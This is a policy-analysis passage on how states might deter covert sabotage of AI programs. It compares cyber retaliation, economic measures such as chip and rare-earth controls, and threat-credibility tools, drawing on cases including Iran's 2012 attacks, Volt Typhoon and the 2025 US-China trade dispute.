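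In August 2012, malware destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, though oil production continued. At about the same time, hackers began flooding the websites of American banks, including Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, with so much traffic that customers could not reach their accounts. These attacks continued in waves until 2013. In 2016, American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks, which they said had cost the banks tens of millions of dollars.

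The best evidence that Iran was retaliating comes from a secret National Security Agency (NSA) memo of April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) reported that the NSA had intercepted communications indicating that the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector". According to the memo, senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. The NSA wrote the memo for its own director, so it had little reason to invent a motive that made the US partly responsible.

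But "Western activities" could include sanctions as well as Stuxnet. Western governments had cut major Iranian banks off from international payments in 2012, which would also explain why the hackers chose banks. The group that claimed responsibility for the attacks said it was protesting an American-made video that insulted the Prophet Muhammad, although that may have been a cover story.

The evidence about Aramco is weaker. Iran's oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012, and TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) says the memo suggests that Iran was responding to that attack. But in the passage The Intercept quotes, the NSA wrote only that Iran had shown an ability to learn from others. Iran could have copied the April attack in retaliation, or simply because it had worked. The hackers who claimed responsibility for the Aramco attack blamed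 Saudi policy in Syria and Bahrain.

The bank attacks may have been a response to Stuxnet, but they came more than two years after the damage. They hit private companies that had no part in the sabotage, and Iran never publicly described them as punishment for it. Another government could have learned from the episode that Iran might retaliate, but not which acts would provoke it or how severe the response would be.

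The bank attacks did not stop American operations. According to TimesLIVE, the NSA recorded in the same memo that it had worked with its British counterpart on "multiple high-priority surges" against Iran, and the US was preparing for possible cyber or conventional war. CFR suggests that Iranian officials, like American ones, had concluded that cyber weapons are too cheap not to use. Sanctions and the election of a more moderate Iranian president explain the start of serious nuclear negotiations between the US and Iran in 2013 better than the bank attacks do.

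Iran showed that it would target Israel's civilian infrastructure when it attacked Israeli water systems in 2020, but this did not deter Israel either. Bahrami and colleagues attribute several later attacks on Iran to Israel. The first paralyzed the railways in July 2021. Another disabled about 80% of the country's 4,300 fuel stations that October, and one in 2022 caused a spill of molten steel and a fire at a steelworks.

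Iran has since found it harder to retaliate. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, judged in its annual threat assessment that Iran struggled to respond in kind to Israeli cyberattacks during the June 2025 war. In March 2026, a hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company in retaliation for US attacks. Those attacks were continuing when ODNI published its assessment later that month.

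This record can't show how many operations the US or Israel considered and dropped for fear of Iran's response. But it contains no example of cyber retaliation stopping a stronger state that badly wanted to disrupt a rival's program, and the harm Iran did in 2012 was small compared with what the US and Israel hoped to gain.

### Volt Typhoon

China has prepared to carry out more severe cyberattacks. By mid-2021, a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon had begun breaking into communications, power, water and transport networks on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that Microsoft concluded in May 2023, with medium confidence, that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the US and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024, American agencies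 said with high confidence that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt infrastructure, and that they had been inside some networks for at least five years. The agencies did not think this was ordinary spying, partly because water utilities hold few secrets worth stealing.

Discovery set Volt Typhoon back less than one might expect. In December 2023 the FBI dismantled the network of hijacked routers that the hackers used to hide their activity. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that they had already begun building a second network by then and used it more heavily after the FBI's operation. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. Energy Department facilities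 and utilities were among those affected, according to sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen, who found the second network, warned that they had not seen everything the group does (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network*, 2026). American officials therefore can't be sure how much access China still has. That uncertainty might help China deter the US, because a threat based on hidden access is stronger if the target knows some access exists but can't find all of it.

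### Whether hidden access can deter

Chinese officials seem to have tried once to use intrusions into US infrastructure as a deterrent. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, indicated that the intrusions were a result of American military support for Taiwan. He did not say outright that China was responsible, according to the Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025), but most of the American delegation took his remarks as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan. Asked about the meeting, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the US of using cybersecurity to smear China.

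China could hint at the threat without revealing its hackers' methods because American agencies had already publicized the intrusions. The US may have tried something similar with Russia. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that American hackers had placed code inside Russia's power grid. White House officials told the newspaper they had no national security objection to publishing the details, which suggests they did not mind Russia finding out. Both governments could make a vague threat while keeping most of their access secret and denying everything in public.

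Wang's vague threat connected the intrusions to Taiwan, so American officials would have no particular reason to expect the same response if they sabotaged a Chinese AI laboratory. China could extend the warning to such sabotage, but it would then have to explain which acts the warning covered, and it publicly denies having the access that the threat depends on.

The warning may also have made relations worse. According to the Journal, Wang spoke after the Americans had stressed how dangerous such access was and how far the US would view it as an act of war. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) urged President Trump to raise the intrusions with President Xi at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing. If a state prepares access to deter sabotage, its rival may think it is preparing to attack.

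American assessments from 2026 agree that China is preparing to disrupt infrastructure but are less clear about how much damage it could do. ODNI expects that if the US intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. ODNI's assessment does not name Volt Typhoon. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticizes this omission, and The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks. In October, an official at the US cyber defense agency said that hackers affiliated with Beijing wanted to be able to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing" (ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*).

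The threat of a cyberattack is a much weaker deterrent if the damage is recoverable. In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026, the AI agent playing Beijing concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. In a war over Taiwan, that delay might decide whether American forces arrive in time, but it would be a much milder punishment for sabotage. A 2014 study for two American trade associations estimated that a five-day closure of those ports would cost $1.9 billion a day, or $9.5 billion in all. That is less than a tenth of the $100 billion loss in the earlier example of sabotage, and an American government that expected Chinese AI to dominate the world would readily accept it.

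China could do far more harm by attacking power and water systems for longer, but that would probably kill people. Its hidden access is therefore more likely to make the US hesitate over a limited operation than to stop one that American leaders consider essential.

### The saboteur's AI program or its infrastructure

A victim retaliating by cyberattack could target the saboteur's AI program or civilian infrastructure such as power, transport and banking. The AI program is the more obvious match, but a purely digital attack on it may do little damage, since its developers can restore their last uncorrupted backup. Subtle interference that went unnoticed for months could do more damage, but the saboteur would not recognize it as punishment until it discovered the interference, and it could then start repairs.

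Like other replies in kind, a retaliatory cyberattack would do even less harm to a state with little AI. Even China might lose less than the US would from a similar attack because, as Stokes writes in the CNAS report, AGI is not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley.

Almost every state depends on electricity, fuel and banks, so threats against infrastructure can be used on saboteurs that have no major AI program to threaten. The attacks on Iran's fuel stations show that hackers can repeat such attacks. Iran had two years to improve its defenses after the first attack in 2021, but in December 2023 the same group struck again and disabled about 70% of the stations. The group said it could have disabled them all, and it had warned the emergency services before the 2021 attack. Motorists queued for fuel after both attacks, but neither attack visibly changed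 Iran's policy toward Israel.

Cyber retaliation is easier to justify legally if it only temporarily disrupts the saboteur's own AI program. Countermeasures have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and a cyberattack that pauses a training run could meet both conditions. A blackout that shut down hospitals would be much harder to defend, and if it killed people, the saboteur could claim that the retaliating state had committed an armed attack.

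Infrastructure is also the more dangerous target because hackers may lose control of the damage. In 2017, malware that Russian military intelligence released against Ukrainian companies spread around the world and did about $10 billion in damage, some of it in Russia. If the victim's malware disabled hospitals in a third country, the victim would make new enemies, and the saboteur might not believe the damage was accidental.

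A cyberattack on the saboteur's own AI program carries a different risk of escalation. A saboteur that acted out of fear of subjugation would see its rival trying to keep it behind, confirming its fear, and might feel it had to attack again before it fell further back. The risk of escalation is probably lower than after a deadly blackout, but it is highest with the saboteur that most needs deterring.

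The victim could attack financial targets such as government payments or the security services' funds. In June 2025, hackers destroyed $90 million at an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange instead of stealing it. This kind of attack hurts the people in power without putting hospitals at risk, but a loss of $90 million would not deter a government that thought its survival was at stake.

### Whether advanced AI strengthens the reply

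Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could remove most of the weaknesses of cyber weapons. If AI systems constantly found new flaws and repaired lost access, losing any one route into a rival's systems would matter little. A government could then demonstrate its skill by breaking into a minor target and letting the rival close that route. The threat would come from its ability to keep finding new routes, which it could reveal without losing.

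Suppose the victim has one way into an important network, with a 40% chance that it still works when needed. If AI gave the victim five such routes and they failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 92%. But the saboteur might close several at once by overhauling its security, so the true chance would be lower. Volt Typhoon's recovery after 2023 suggests that a well-staffed group can already replace some of the access it loses.

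AI's ability to break into computers has improved quickly:

- In August 2025, AI systems in a US government contest found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in software, up from 37% a year earlier, and fixed 68% of them.
- In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude in operations ranging from reconnaissance to data theft.
- In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software.
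- In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to CSIS, they combined stolen passwords with previously unknown flaws.

These results are much stronger evidence that AI can get into networks than that it can cause lasting damage once inside. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledged in March 2026 that there was no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign run with AI. The contest showed that defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws. Bahrami and colleagues accept this but think attackers have the advantage for now, because an attacker needs only one way in and utilities are slow to adopt new defenses. If defenders catch up, a saboteur with good AI could fix flaws in its networks faster than the victim could find new ways in.

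A state that had just lost its largest training site could probably still use AI to retaliate. A finished model fits on a few storage drives and needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so the victim could run a copy elsewhere. Any access its hackers had already prepared in the saboteur's networks would survive an attack on the data center, and the hackers themselves would still be available.

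Cyber retaliation would be weaker if the saboteur had disabled all the victim's large data centers, because searching thousands of networks for flaws takes a lot of computing power. The victim might also have to use an older model if it suspected that the saboteur had tampered with the newest one. Its government could reduce both risks by keeping tested copies of its models and a reserve of chips at separate military sites.

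Delay would do more harm. Suppose the victim has prepared 50 routes into the saboteur's networks, and 10% of those remaining stop working each month. Before the attack, the victim's AI finds enough new routes to replace the lost ones. If the attack ends that work, about 40 will be left after two months and 27 after six. The victim could therefore retaliate heavily for a missile strike, whose source it would know within hours. Identifying a covert saboteur might take six months, and the saboteur, with its own AI intact, could use that time to close the remaining routes even faster.

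## Economic retaliation

A victim of covert sabotage will probably still control its exports, banks and markets after a six-month investigation, but by then it may have lost any hidden access to its rival's networks. The victim can also describe an economic threat openly, because a rival that depends on an imported metal may need years to find another source, even with warning. Trade restrictions cause no physical destruction, so leaders can usually order them with less fear of war than they would a missile strike.

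### How a cutoff does harm

To retaliate economically, the victim must control something the saboteur cannot quickly replace, such as a component, a payment system or money held abroad. The victim's government orders companies or banks to cut off access. Both sides lose, because the saboteur's factories run short while the victim's companies lose customers. Over time, the saboteur reduces its loss by drawing on stockpiles, smuggling, finding other suppliers or making the product itself.

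The total harm from a trade measure depends largely on how quickly the saboteur finds substitutes. Suppose the measure in the earlier example, which would do 120 in harm, causes a loss of 12 in the first month, and the monthly loss then shrinks by 10% a month as the saboteur finds substitutes. If the saboteur builds up a stockpile before attacking that covers the first six months of the measure, and uses that time to find substitutes, its losses start at about 6.4 a month and total only 64. With a 70% chance of attribution and a 90% chance of retaliation, the expected punishment falls from about 76 to 40. The saboteur's expected gain is 60, so the stockpile alone is enough to make the attack worthwhile. The victim might notice the stockpiling, but governments also stockpile for ordinary reasons.

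### Weaponized interdependence

Few states can cut off a great power from something important. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that this is because global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, as new users join the networks that most others already use. A state with authority over a hub can exploit other countries' dependence on it, which they call weaponized interdependence. Many scholars had instead expected globalization to spread power widely, with countries depending on each other about equally.

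A state that controls a hub can cut a rival off from it, which is called the "chokepoint effect", or monitor what passes through it, which is called the "panopticon effect". The second term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else.

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, shows both effects. Banks in more than 200 countries use its messaging system to arrange payments. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under American pressure, the EU required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. A victim of AI sabotage might use similar records to trace payments to the people responsible, so control of a hub could help with attribution as well as punishment.

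Farrell and Newman add that a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. They doubt that the EU, with its fragmented decision-making, could have cut Iran off without American pressure, or that the US could easily have done so against united European opposition. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub to control because there are too many suppliers.

### Chips, minerals, banks and assets

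| Instrument | Who could use it | How soon it hurts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | The US and its allies, against China and most other states | Months or years, because installed chips keep working | Years, until the target can make its own |
| Controls on rare earths and other critical minerals | China, against almost any industrial country | Weeks or months, once stocks run low | Several years, until other refineries open |
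| Financial sanctions | The US and EU, against states that rely on dollars and euros | Days | Years, but less severe as the target finds other channels |
| Freezing or seizing assets | Any state that holds the target's property | At once | Until the holder returns the property |

The US has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. Its rules also apply to many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, including chips from Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, so Dutch cooperation matters too. These controls affect a rival's future data centers more than its existing ones.

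A cutoff can hurt a single company much faster. In April 2018, the US banned American firms from supplying the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which stopped its main operations within a month. The US lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine. But a convincing demonstration of a chokepoint also gives rivals more reason to reduce their dependence on it. According to Farrell and Newman, the ZTE ban seems to have led China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

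Export controls can slow a rival's AI program, but they are not sabotage, because a government that imposes them openly decides what companies under its authority may sell. States commonly restrict exports on security grounds, and this is generally lawful, although China has challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization.

The existing controls also do little to deter sabotage. In EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Daniel Drezner compares them to the Cold War embargo on technology for the Soviet Union, which the West imposed without making any real demand. China cannot get the controls lifted by refraining from sabotaging American data centers. To deter sabotage, the US would have to threaten to withhold something that China can still buy.

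China's strongest instrument is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in electric motors, missile guidance and chipmaking. In 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A new mine elsewhere therefore does not end dependence on China if its ore still has to be refined there. After China held up shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer, but a decade later it still relied on China for about 60% of its supply, down from about 90%.

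Financial sanctions take effect fastest, but they do not always change policy quickly. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012, and Iran made lifting the ban a priority in the talks that produced the nuclear agreement three years later. Western governments had several major Russian banks disconnected in 2022, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (2025) finds that, on average, sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by relatively little. Cutting off China's largest banks would hurt the countries that ordered it much more than the Iranian and Russian cutoffs did, because they would struggle to pay for Chinese goods.

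A government can also freeze a rival's assets, which blocks their use, or seize them permanently. Freezing leaves the government something to bargain with. The US froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets in November 1979, after militants took American diplomats hostage, and released much of the money as part of the deal that freed the hostages 14 months later. The law on countermeasures also favors freezing, because it can be reversed.

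China held about $700 billion in US government debt in 2025, seven times the $100 billion loss in the earlier example of a sabotage attack. Freezing those holdings would be a serious punishment, but China could sell much of the debt before attacking, and has already reduced its holdings from about $1.3 trillion in 2013. Other governments might also move their reserves out of dollars if they thought theirs could be frozen next. China could respond by seizing American companies' factories and offices in China.

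### The US-China exchange of 2025

Neither the US nor China has used these instruments to punish AI sabotage. The closest evidence comes from their trade dispute, in which each retaliated against the other's tariffs and export controls. In December 2024, the Biden administration tightened its chip export controls. China responded a day later by banning exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors and military equipment.

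President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in February and March 2025 and announced a much larger increase on April 2. Two days later, China announced a matching tariff and began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, and the magnets made from them, to any country. The US then raised its tariffs to 145%, and China raised its to 125%. The US also blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier export controls.

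The rare earth controls caused shortages within weeks. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets. The two governments cut tariffs that month, but the US then accused China of withholding licenses and restricted exports of chip-design software. In June they agreed to ease both sets of restrictions. The US let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the deal on magnets.

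The dispute escalated again on September 29, when the US extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. On October 9, China announced controls on more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products containing them. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that the rules covered technology in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The US had long claimed similar authority over foreign companies through its chip controls. China also said it would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

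Trump and President Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China suspended its October controls, the US suspended its rule on subsidiaries, and the average American tariff on Chinese goods fell from 57% to 47%. But China kept its April licensing rules, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). The White House said Beijing had agreed to issue general licenses that would in effect remove the April restrictions, but Beijing had not confirmed this when the Taiwanese financial news site Anue reported the claim.

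### The truce in late 2026

The truce lasted the year, and on November 9, 2026, China extended the suspension of its October controls to January 10, 2027. The US suspended planned measures against Chinese shipping. On November 24, China extended its separate suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to January 27, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China still requires licenses for these exports and prohibits sales to the US military.

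Supplies have not fully recovered. Rare earth exports to the US in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs data reported by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

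American officials hope to reduce the dependence. Trump said in November that the US would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) calls this overly optimistic and reports that China is expected to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. It also quotes a UBS analyst who says that Washington is tightening limits on China's access to advanced AI chips through data centers in other countries, and that Beijing has warned of countermeasures if Washington proceeds.

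### Whether retaliation changed policy

The H20 decision is the best evidence that economic retaliation can change a rival's AI policy, because a US cabinet member linked it to magnets. The suspension of the rule on subsidiaries is further evidence. In December 2025, Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

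But the US had reasons besides rare earths for these decisions. Nvidia had lobbied to keep selling to China, and some officials argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Some of the measures the US dropped dated only from the dispute itself, so giving them up was a small concession. The US continued to withhold Nvidia's best chips, and neither country abandoned its effort to lead in AI.

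Economic retaliation has a poorer record as a deterrent. China's mineral ban of December 2024 did not prevent the American tariffs of April 2025, and its April rare earth controls did not prevent the subsidiary rule in September. Both sides held back more after seeing how much the other could hurt them, and neither ended the truce during its first year, though either could have. Beijing's warning about overseas data centers may be a better test, because it concerns a measure that directly affects AI and that Washington has not yet fully carried out.

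The exchange also shows how a country can lose economic leverage. Chinese exports to the US fell by about a fifth in 2025, but China sold more elsewhere and ended the year with a record trade surplus of nearly $1.2 trillion. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing within a few years, partly because Beijing had banned its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Because of that ban, a US threat to withhold the chips would put little pressure on China.

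### Threats compared with sanctions

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policy. The success rate ranges from 27% to 56%, depending on how success is defined and whether cases that were unresolved or had no known outcome are included.

| What counts as success | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
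|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 41% | 56% |
| The sender gets more of what it wanted than the target does | 32% | 44% |

An older dispute produced an even wider range of estimates. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 sanctions cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 35%. The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40, which would put the rate at 4%. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he thought that force had settled 18 of the others and that in eight more the target never made the demanded concession. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to a result without being its only cause, and Pape continued the argument in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. His standard is right for judging whether sanctions can replace force,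 but it is too strict for a victim that plans to use them alongside other threats.

Sanctions may work best when they are threatened but not imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a target that expects to give in eventually does better to give in before it suffers the losses. Lacy and Niou reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. Governments then mostly impose sanctions on targets that have already decided to endure them, so the poor record of imposed sanctions understates the value of threats.

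Morgan and colleagues' figures give this idea some support. Under the broader definition of success, which includes negotiated settlements, 262 of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat succeeded (46%), compared with 314 of the 845 cases in which states imposed sanctions (37%). But the 46% figure overstates how well threats work, because it leaves out threats that failed and led to sanctions. If every case had begun with a threat, only 19% of threats would have worked on their own. Some states imposed sanctions without warning, so the true figure is between 19% and 46%.

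None of these rates can be applied directly to AI sabotage. Almost half the cases were trade disputes, where the target had much less at stake than a state that fears subjugation. Most were also attempts to change a policy that the target had already adopted. A standing threat to punish future sabotage would enter the data only if somebody defied it, so the database leaves out deterrent threats that worked. Morgan and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, since counting every country that never broke a sanctions law would credit the law with deterring states that had no wish to break it.

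Economic retaliation is more likely to work when allies join in. When several states acted together, the target gave in about 51% of the time, compared with 31% when one state acted alone. A victim of AI sabotage would therefore benefit from evidence it could share with allies. But even a broad coalition might struggle against China. Teaching slides from MIT Seminar XXI describe great powers as the states most able and willing to resist sanctions.

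### What a saboteur would expect

A saboteur has good reason to believe a threat of economic retaliation. The US and China both accepted losses in a 2025 dispute over tariffs and export controls, so either would probably accept similar losses after an attack on its AI program. The threat should therefore help to deter a rival that trades heavily with the victim and stands to gain only moderately from sabotage.

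Chip controls could also reduce what a saboteur gains from an attack. If a saboteur disabled the leader's program to catch up, the victim and its allies could cut off the saboteur's remaining supply of advanced chips and equipment. The saboteur would then find it harder to use the time it had gained. This would be a lawful way to slow the saboteur's program, but it would have little effect if the saboteur already had enough chips for its next training run or wanted only to delay the leader.

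Economic retaliation is least suited to deterring a saboteur that fears for its survival. In the earlier example, such a state had an expected gain of 600. At the same odds of attribution and retaliation, economic losses would have to reach about 950 to deter it, eight times the harm of the trade measure. Delay weakens the deterrent further, because a government that expects the AI race to be decided within a year will care little about losses that arrive in the second year.

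The victim could threaten a much more severe cutoff, but that might remove the main advantage of economic retaliation, its lower risk of war. In the summer of 1941, the US froze Japan's assets and stopped supplying it with oil. About 80% of Japan's oil had come from the US, and Japan's leaders expected their reserves to run down within two years or so. They decided to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia while they still could, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the US Navy from interfering. Japan was already fighting in China and had other reasons for expansion, but the embargo meant it had to act before its oil ran out.

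A victim has little left to threaten against a state already under heavy sanctions. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and American imports from Russia fell from about $30 billion in 2021 to about $3 billion in 2024. The US could still threaten the foreign companies and banks that handle Russian oil, but this would cause a dispute with China and India. It could also ease some sanctions and threaten to restore them if Russia sabotaged its AI program, but many US allies would oppose easing them.

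## Making the threat believable, and whether that is wise

A victim that finds each kind of retaliation too mild or too hard to believe could threaten several at once. In the earlier example, a cyber reply would do 30 in harm to the saboteur, and a careful missile strike on a target with no nuclear role would do 80. If the saboteur saw a 90% chance of facing both once the victim had identified it, its expected punishment would be 0.7 × 0.9 × 110, or about 69, which exceeds its expected gain of 60. But the victim would lose 55 by carrying out both replies and gain only 40 from retaliating, so the saboteur could doubt that it would face both even if it believed either threat alone.

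### Graduated replies and public pledges

A graduated set of replies, from mild to severe, is still useful. The victim can fit its reply to the damage and to the strength of the evidence, so a saboteur cannot assume that a small attack will go unanswered because the only available reply is too drastic. The approach fails if the victim always picks the mildest reply, the danger that Baliga and colleagues identified. If the government publishes the whole list, a saboteur can also work out what retaliation each kind of attack would bring and decide that one of them is still worthwhile.

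A public pledge to retaliate helps most when the threat is already close to believable, because retaliating would bring the victim only a small net loss. Suppose the victim has promised to use both replies and would lose 20 in standing at home and abroad if it broke its word. After an attack, it loses 15 by retaliating and 20 by backing down, so it retaliates. The large conventional strike in the earlier example would leave the victim 180 worse off, and few governments would lose that much by breaking a promise.

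Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that leaders dislike rigid commitments because they want room to maneuver, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats. In August 2012, for example, President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. When a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus a year later, he held off on airstrikes and accepted a deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. His warning had not deterred the attack, though the threat of strikes probably helped get the deal.

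A government can also use physical deployments to make backing down harder. During the Cold War, the American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Mueller mentions a similar measure, placing assets that a rival might attack near civilian populations so that escalation looks more likely. For data centers, this would mean using the neighbors as hostages. It would also conflict with current commercial plans, since developers intend to build 67% of new American sites in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to *Data Center Warfare*.

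### Ambiguity and red lines

The victim also has to decide how precisely to define the attacks it will punish. If it draws a clear line at missile strikes, a saboteur may treat anything less as safe. If it keeps the line vague, the saboteur has more reason to fear retaliation for a covert operation but may also hope to get away with a missile strike.

The two attacks from the earlier example show the trade-off. As before, the victim would identify the culprit in 40% of covert operations and in every missile strike, and retaliation would do 200 in harm. Suppose that if the victim draws a clear line at missiles, the saboteur expects retaliation for 10% of identified covert operations and 80% of missile strikes. If the line is vague, the saboteur expects retaliation for 40% of each.

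| | Covert operation | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteur's expected gain | 30 | 90 |
| Expected punishment with a clear line at missiles | 8 | 160 |
| Expected punishment with a vague line | 32 | 80 |

The clear line deters only the missile strike and the vague one only the covert operation. A victim could deter both by promising retaliation for missile strikes and staying vague about everything else, much as Baliga and colleagues recommend. This works only if the saboteur sees the vague threat as a real risk. A saboteur that has seen earlier sabotage go unpunished may put the chance of retaliation much closer to 10% than to 40%.

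Harding, in the CSIS essay that urged the US to protect critical American companies, favors a different ambiguity, in which the government leaves open which companies its promise covers. She intends this to keep the protection broad while leaving the president free to decide how to act. A saboteur could first attack a smaller firm, such as a chip supplier, to find out whether the promise applied.

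### Prepared plans and delegated authority

Preparation also changes what the saboteur expects, because a prepared victim is less likely to hesitate until the crisis has passed. Ministers can agree in advance what evidence they would need and which responses they would consider, and officials can draft sanctions and rehearse with allies. These preparations deter only if the saboteur knows about some of them, so governments usually publicize exercises but keep the details secret. A plan can still fail if the attack differs from the one it was designed for.

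Delegation goes further by letting somebody other than the head of government order the response. President Eisenhower secretly gave some American commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. That reason for delegating applies poorly to AI sabotage, because losing a data center does not stop a president from giving orders, and the submarines, banks and trade officials needed for retaliation would still be there the next day. Delegation would save time that the victim mostly does not need, and it would raise the risk of punishing the wrong state. An automatic response, which Mueller describes as perhaps the ultimate way to make a threat credible, would raise that risk further.

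Automatic sanctions are less dangerous because a government can lift them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a "snapback" provision. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. The prospect of snapback did not keep Iran within the agreement's limits, which it had been breaking since 2019, a year after the US withdrew. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China rejected this as invalid. A legislature could similarly require sanctions on any state that the government identified as having sabotaged an AI site, but the government could avoid imposing them by declining to name a culprit.

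### Critical infrastructure and sites abroad

Governments can mark AI sites as important without promising any particular response. The US recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and in June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 that he said should be off limits to cyberattack. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) explains that AI data centers fall under several sectors instead of having their own, so no single agency is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on them. The group wants the government to make them the seventeenth sector.

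Such a designation might make a saboteur think the US would take an attack more seriously, but the larger benefit would probably be better attribution. The American Security Project observes that companies rarely report physical intrusions at data centers because nobody requires them to, and the industry would face tailored reporting rules if it had its own sector. Designation alone is a weak deterrent, though. Volt Typhoon's hackers spent at least five years inside networks in sectors the US had already designated.

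When a data center is abroad, it is less clear which country would retaliate for sabotage. OpenAI's Stargate program includes sites in Norway and Japan, both of which have defense treaties with the US. A missile strike there would already risk war with the US, and NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack can also trigger collective defense. An explicit guarantee for the data centers would mainly help where the treaty is weaker or the attack less obvious. The guarantee can fail if the ally and the US want different responses. Norway might prefer a diplomatic protest to war over an American company's data center, while a host that wants a strong response may doubt that the US would fight over a site outside its own borders.

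The Gulf offers some evidence on whether security commitments deter attacks, although all of it comes from a war already under way. In a 2023 agreement, the US and Bahrain promised to meet immediately and decide on a response if either faced external aggression. In October 2025, President Trump ordered that the US regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to American security. Neither commitment stopped an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard from listing technology sites in both countries as targets in March 2026. By then, Iran had already damaged the Amazon site in Bahrain.

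### What governments had promised by late 2026

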